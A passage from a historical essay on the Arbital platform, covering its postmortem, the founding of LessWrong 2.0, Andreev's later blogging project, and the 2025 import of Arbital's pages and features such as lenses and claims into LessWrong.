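A commenter who had worked in startups thought the team could have checked its assumptions with far less effort. They could have asked people to write explanations before building anything, or put one of Yudkowsky's guides on a plain web page and seen whether readers signed up for more. Andreev argued in defence that a working product would let the team try many things, though they tried only a few.

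The complaints about speed and access probably explain some of the lost readers and comments. They explain the mathematics phase less well, because anyone could submit a page then and the team was actively looking for authors. Yuan's account is better evidence for that phase, because he was able to write, had a personal invitation and still declined. It supports Andreev's observation that people would not do the work, but suggests that Andreev put the point too generally, since Yuan was happily writing mathematics for strangers on another site, without pay, because it gave him a question to answer and somebody to thank him. Jan, an early organiser of the Czech Wikipedia, similarly said that feedback, responsibility and standing among their colleagues keep Wikipedia's volunteers going. alexei broadly agreed, but replied that Bruylant had done some work of this kind part time.

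Yuan found that incentives were missing, which makes Yudkowsky's diagnosis plausible but does not show that his particular solution would have worked. He did not describe it in those replies, and nobody tried it on users. Andreev agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky's vision had not been fully tried, but he thought nobody could try it without Yudkowsky and advised anyone interested to start their own project.

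## What the websites show: LessWrong 2.0 and the move of Arbital's pages

By the time Andreev published his postmortem, two people from Arbital, Oliver Habryka and Eric Rogstad, had helped start LessWrong 2.0. Habryka was leading the new site, which had opened for public testing in September 2017. It used some ideas from Arbital but had its own code. In 2025, it also took over Arbital's pages.

### People and ideas

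Habryka had recently left the Centre for Effective Altruism when he went for a walk with Matthew Graves on New Year's Eve, apparently in 2016. Habryka said he might revive LessWrong. Graves, who posts as Vaniver, replied that the forum's users had declared him its "benevolent dictator for life", and that Habryka was welcome to try.

In September 2017 Habryka wrote that he had delayed starting the work by a few months because he vaguely expected Arbital to solve the problems he had in mind, although Arbital had never really promised to. He counted those months as wasted. A commenter had warned in 2016 that Andreev's hints about Arbital might cause this kind of delay, and Habryka quoted the warning in his plan.

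He had been working on LessWrong for about four months by then, so he must have started around May 2017, after his time at Arbital. His job at Arbital was probably brief. His biography on *The LessWrong Team*, the forum's staff page, mentions the Centre for Effective Altruism but not Arbital.

Rogstad, who had left Arbital when the team split, helped Habryka with the new site's architecture and infrastructure. He also donated $10,000, and the Centre for Effective Altruism gave a grant of $80,000. Habryka has said he was not very good at coding when he began, so help from an engineer who had just spent a year on a similar site was probably worth more to him than the money. MIRI let Graves, by then a staff writer there, spend some of his working time on the site. Legally, though, LessWrong 2.0 was a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills and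 that Anna Salamon had helped found.

In *Welcome to Lesswrong 2.0*, a 2017 post for people testing the closed version, the new team described Arbital's original vision as a significant inspiration, particularly for Habryka. The team liked Arbital's link previews, which appear when a reader hovers over a link, and its networks of concepts with overview pages. It also wanted several authors to be able to maintain a page together over a long period. But the only Arbital feature it definitely planned to add was the prediction poll, in which readers estimate how likely something is.

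Some other parts of LessWrong 2.0 resemble Arbital's plans but have different origins. Arbital's team never got as far as karma. Habryka's team weighted each user's votes by the base-5 logarithm of their karma, so a vote from a user with 625 points counted four times as much as one from a user with 5. Habryka was also experimenting with a system in which a user's standing depends on upvotes from other trusted users, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. To explain the purpose of the whole site, he quoted at length from the post by Salamon that the Arbital team had answered in 2016.

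### The code

The old LessWrong ran on a copy of Reddit's software from about 2009. Almost every developer who tried to contribute gave up. The software also gave moderators no good way to stop one hostile user, who created hundreds of fake accounts a day to vote down people he disliked.

Habryka's team replaced all this with current web tools and published the code. LessWrong 2.0 had little in common technically with the original Arbital, which its engineers had written in the programming language Go with an early version of Angular, a toolkit for building web pages. It was closer to Andreev's second platform, since both used React, another such toolkit, and a text editor called Slate. But React and Slate are free components that any developer can use. When a reader asked Andreev to publish his own code in 2017, he replied that he couldn't while he was running a business on something so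 similar.

### Andreev's second platform

Andreev wrote in *What's up with Arbital?* that he was not trying to build LessWrong 2.0. His next version would be a blogging platform. He wanted to write it from scratch because the old technology was partly obsolete and the code was full of unnecessary features. He had decided that people would mostly keep doing what they already did, and many already blogged.

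In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev called the plan "Tumblr for mathematicians", after the blogging and social networking site. He started with mathematicians because hardly any blogging software handled their notation well. He emailed more than 100 who had blogs, and many replied enthusiastically. Each user would be able to run several channels, so that a reader could follow Andreev's posts on AI without getting his posts on scuba diving. He planned to return to Arbital's original list of problems once the site had enough users.

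Readers doubted that Andreev would ever return to the original goal. One found it disingenuous to keep the name Arbital. Another said that Medium, a blogging company, had succeeded only by abandoning everything it set out to do. Andreev answered that he could not reach the original goal without mass adoption, so he had to begin with something popular. The disagreement was never settled. From the summer of 2017 he often could not make himself work, and he stopped with the software about 70% finished.

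Andreev later thought Arbital might have become LessWrong 2.0 if the original team had kept to its debate plan. That was possible in early 2017, when LessWrong had no new software and Habryka was still waiting to see what Arbital would do. But Arbital would have had to persuade LessWrong's users to move. Habryka had Graves's permission to rebuild the forum they already used, and they could log in to the new version with their old accounts. In March 2018, users voted on whether the new version should take over the lesswrong.com address.

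Under the postmortem, a commenter, evidently Andreev, wrote that he would love to see LessWrong 2.0 carry out his plan and become a social network. He said it had already taken the first few steps, with rationality in place of mathematics. He had also heard that the Agent Foundations Forum, whose members he regretted not recruiting, might be moving to LessWrong's software.

### Who looked after Arbital

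In 2017 Andreev was fairly sure that the original site would survive, with MIRI maintaining it if necessary, because Yudkowsky relied heavily on features specific to Arbital. When Andreev arranged the transfer to MIRI the next year, he thought the code would probably become public, because several people, including one of the investors, had asked for that. One reader wanted a private copy for writing about places to donate, and offered to write the documentation that others would need to run their own copies.

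MIRI also owns the lesswrong.com domain, according to *The LessWrong Team*, but the LessWrong team runs the site independently. Yudkowsky occasionally advises but no longer helps run it.

Arbital slowly stopped working. By 2024 the search function had broken, and restrictions in the Google hosting service made it very hard to fix.

Volunteers had copied the pages years earlier to GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading LessWrong. Arbital had published its content under a Creative Commons licence that let anyone copy and adapt it if they credited the authors and shared the result on the same terms. The GreaterWrong copy loaded quickly, and people linked to it instead of the original. But it lacked voting on claims, tabs for choosing between lenses, and many smaller features. A second copy, made of static pages, preserves Arbital's list of liked pages.

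### The 2025 import

By 2024, Habryka was thinking about importing all of Arbital into LessWrong. He wanted more writing on LessWrong of the kind people do on a personal wiki, where an author keeps revising a page instead of publishing a post and moving on. His model was the website of the essayist Gwern, whose *Proposal* (2024) discusses combining forums and wikis. LessWrong had wiki pages for the tags that sort its posts, but no good place for readers to find one person's pages. Habryka thought the import might be a natural time to encourage such writing.

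The LessWrong team worked with MIRI to import Arbital's pages rather than try to keep the old site running. The team first redesigned LessWrong's wiki pages, releasing the new design a few weeks early to find bugs and see how many people complained. It then moved Arbital's public pages over, rebuilt many of its features, and announced the result in February 2025 with a reading list of Yudkowsky's best articles.

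As the last step, the team planned to redirect every arbital.com link to the matching page on LessWrong, but only after Yudkowsky had approved the new version. It thought his approval might require substantial changes to the features and design, and hoped to finish within a few weeks.

The team invited anyone to edit the imported pages, especially the unfinished ones. It set a much higher bar for changes to the good pages, above all those written in one author's voice. Since Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment articles, the rule mainly protects his wording. It is unclear how often people edit the pages in 2026, whether the old links now redirect, or whether MIRI sends readers to the new copies.

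Imported pages can keep their old authors and dates. In December 2016, alexei and Eric B wrote a page guessing that Arbital would replace LessWrong. That page is now on LessWrong, still marked as last updated that month. Some of the claims that went with it appear below the text, including one that Arbital's norms should encourage nitpicking.

### What still works

| Arbital feature | On LessWrong since the import |
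|---|---|
| Lenses | Rebuilt as tabs, each with its own link |
| Likes | Rebuilt, with the names of the people who liked a page visible |
| Custom summaries | Rebuilt: authors can write one or more link previews for a page |
| Links to unwritten pages | Rebuilt: they appear in red |
| Claims | Rebuilt: readers can again give a probability |
| Guides and reading paths | Read-only, on imported pages |
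| Prerequisites | Read-only, on imported pages |
| Page speeds and relationships between pages | Read-only, on imported pages |

LessWrong once had a feature almost identical to claims. Readers could enter predictions inside a post, through a service run by Ought, an AI research nonprofit. When Ought closed the service, LessWrong kept the existing predictions, but nobody could add to them. The import gave the team a reason to bring the feature back.

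The read-only features include the system of requisites, on which Arbital's engineers had spent a lot of time. The imported guides keep their structure, but an author who writes a new page on LessWrong cannot mark what it assumes or fit it into a reading path. When a reader asked Andreev in 2018 which features would be worth moving to LessWrong 2.0, he said he most missed link previews and claims, both of which LessWrong now has. He thought developers could move almost everything separately, but that it would be hard to build a system that ordered pages by what they required.

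### Lenses as a way to settle disputes

Yudkowsky had designed lenses for readers with different backgrounds. The LessWrong team also had quarrels between writers in mind.

One of its members explained the reasoning under the announcement. Deciding which edits to accept on a wiki is hardest when someone who knows the subject well thinks they could write a much better page. If they rewrite the existing page, its previous author is likely to be attached to the old version and ask for the change to be undone. With lenses, the newcomer can add a new version beside the old one instead. The site orders the tabs by readers' likes, so a better version can replace the original at the front once enough people have liked it. Each version can also keep one author's voice, while an ordinary wiki page often feels like the work of a committee.

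This avoids an edit war, but it leaves the decision to the users who give likes. A like carries the same weight as a user's strong vote, so established users' likes count for more. Likes also determine the order of LessWrong's main list of concepts, which ranks each page by its most popular lens. A page whose main text scores 30 but which has a lens scoring 50 appears above a page with a score of 40. Soon after the import, a team member said that much of the scoring so far had come from two staff members who had gone through the pages, so the order at that point largely reflected their judgement.

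A new lens also needs readers who will look at both versions, and the original has had longer to collect likes. The team member who explained the system acknowledged that a wiki first has to get people to care about it. Arbital also had lenses, but it never solved that problem.

Some readers found the word "lens" confusing. One thought it meant a particular person's opinionated view of a subject, while another thought it meant a version for a particular audience, such as machine learning programmers. These were the two purposes of a lens.

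The move put the articles on a site where people were already arguing about AI. One reader, who had wondered for about two years why Arbital was separate, was pleased to be able to read the pages without bugs and edit them easily. Another tried to dispute part of the argument in an article on the goals an AI might pursue, but clicking the comment button hid the article and showed a prompt for questions or proposed changes to the page. A team member agreed that the prompt focused too much on changes, but still wanted comments to be less prominent on wiki pages than on posts, because many comments go out of date as the text improves.
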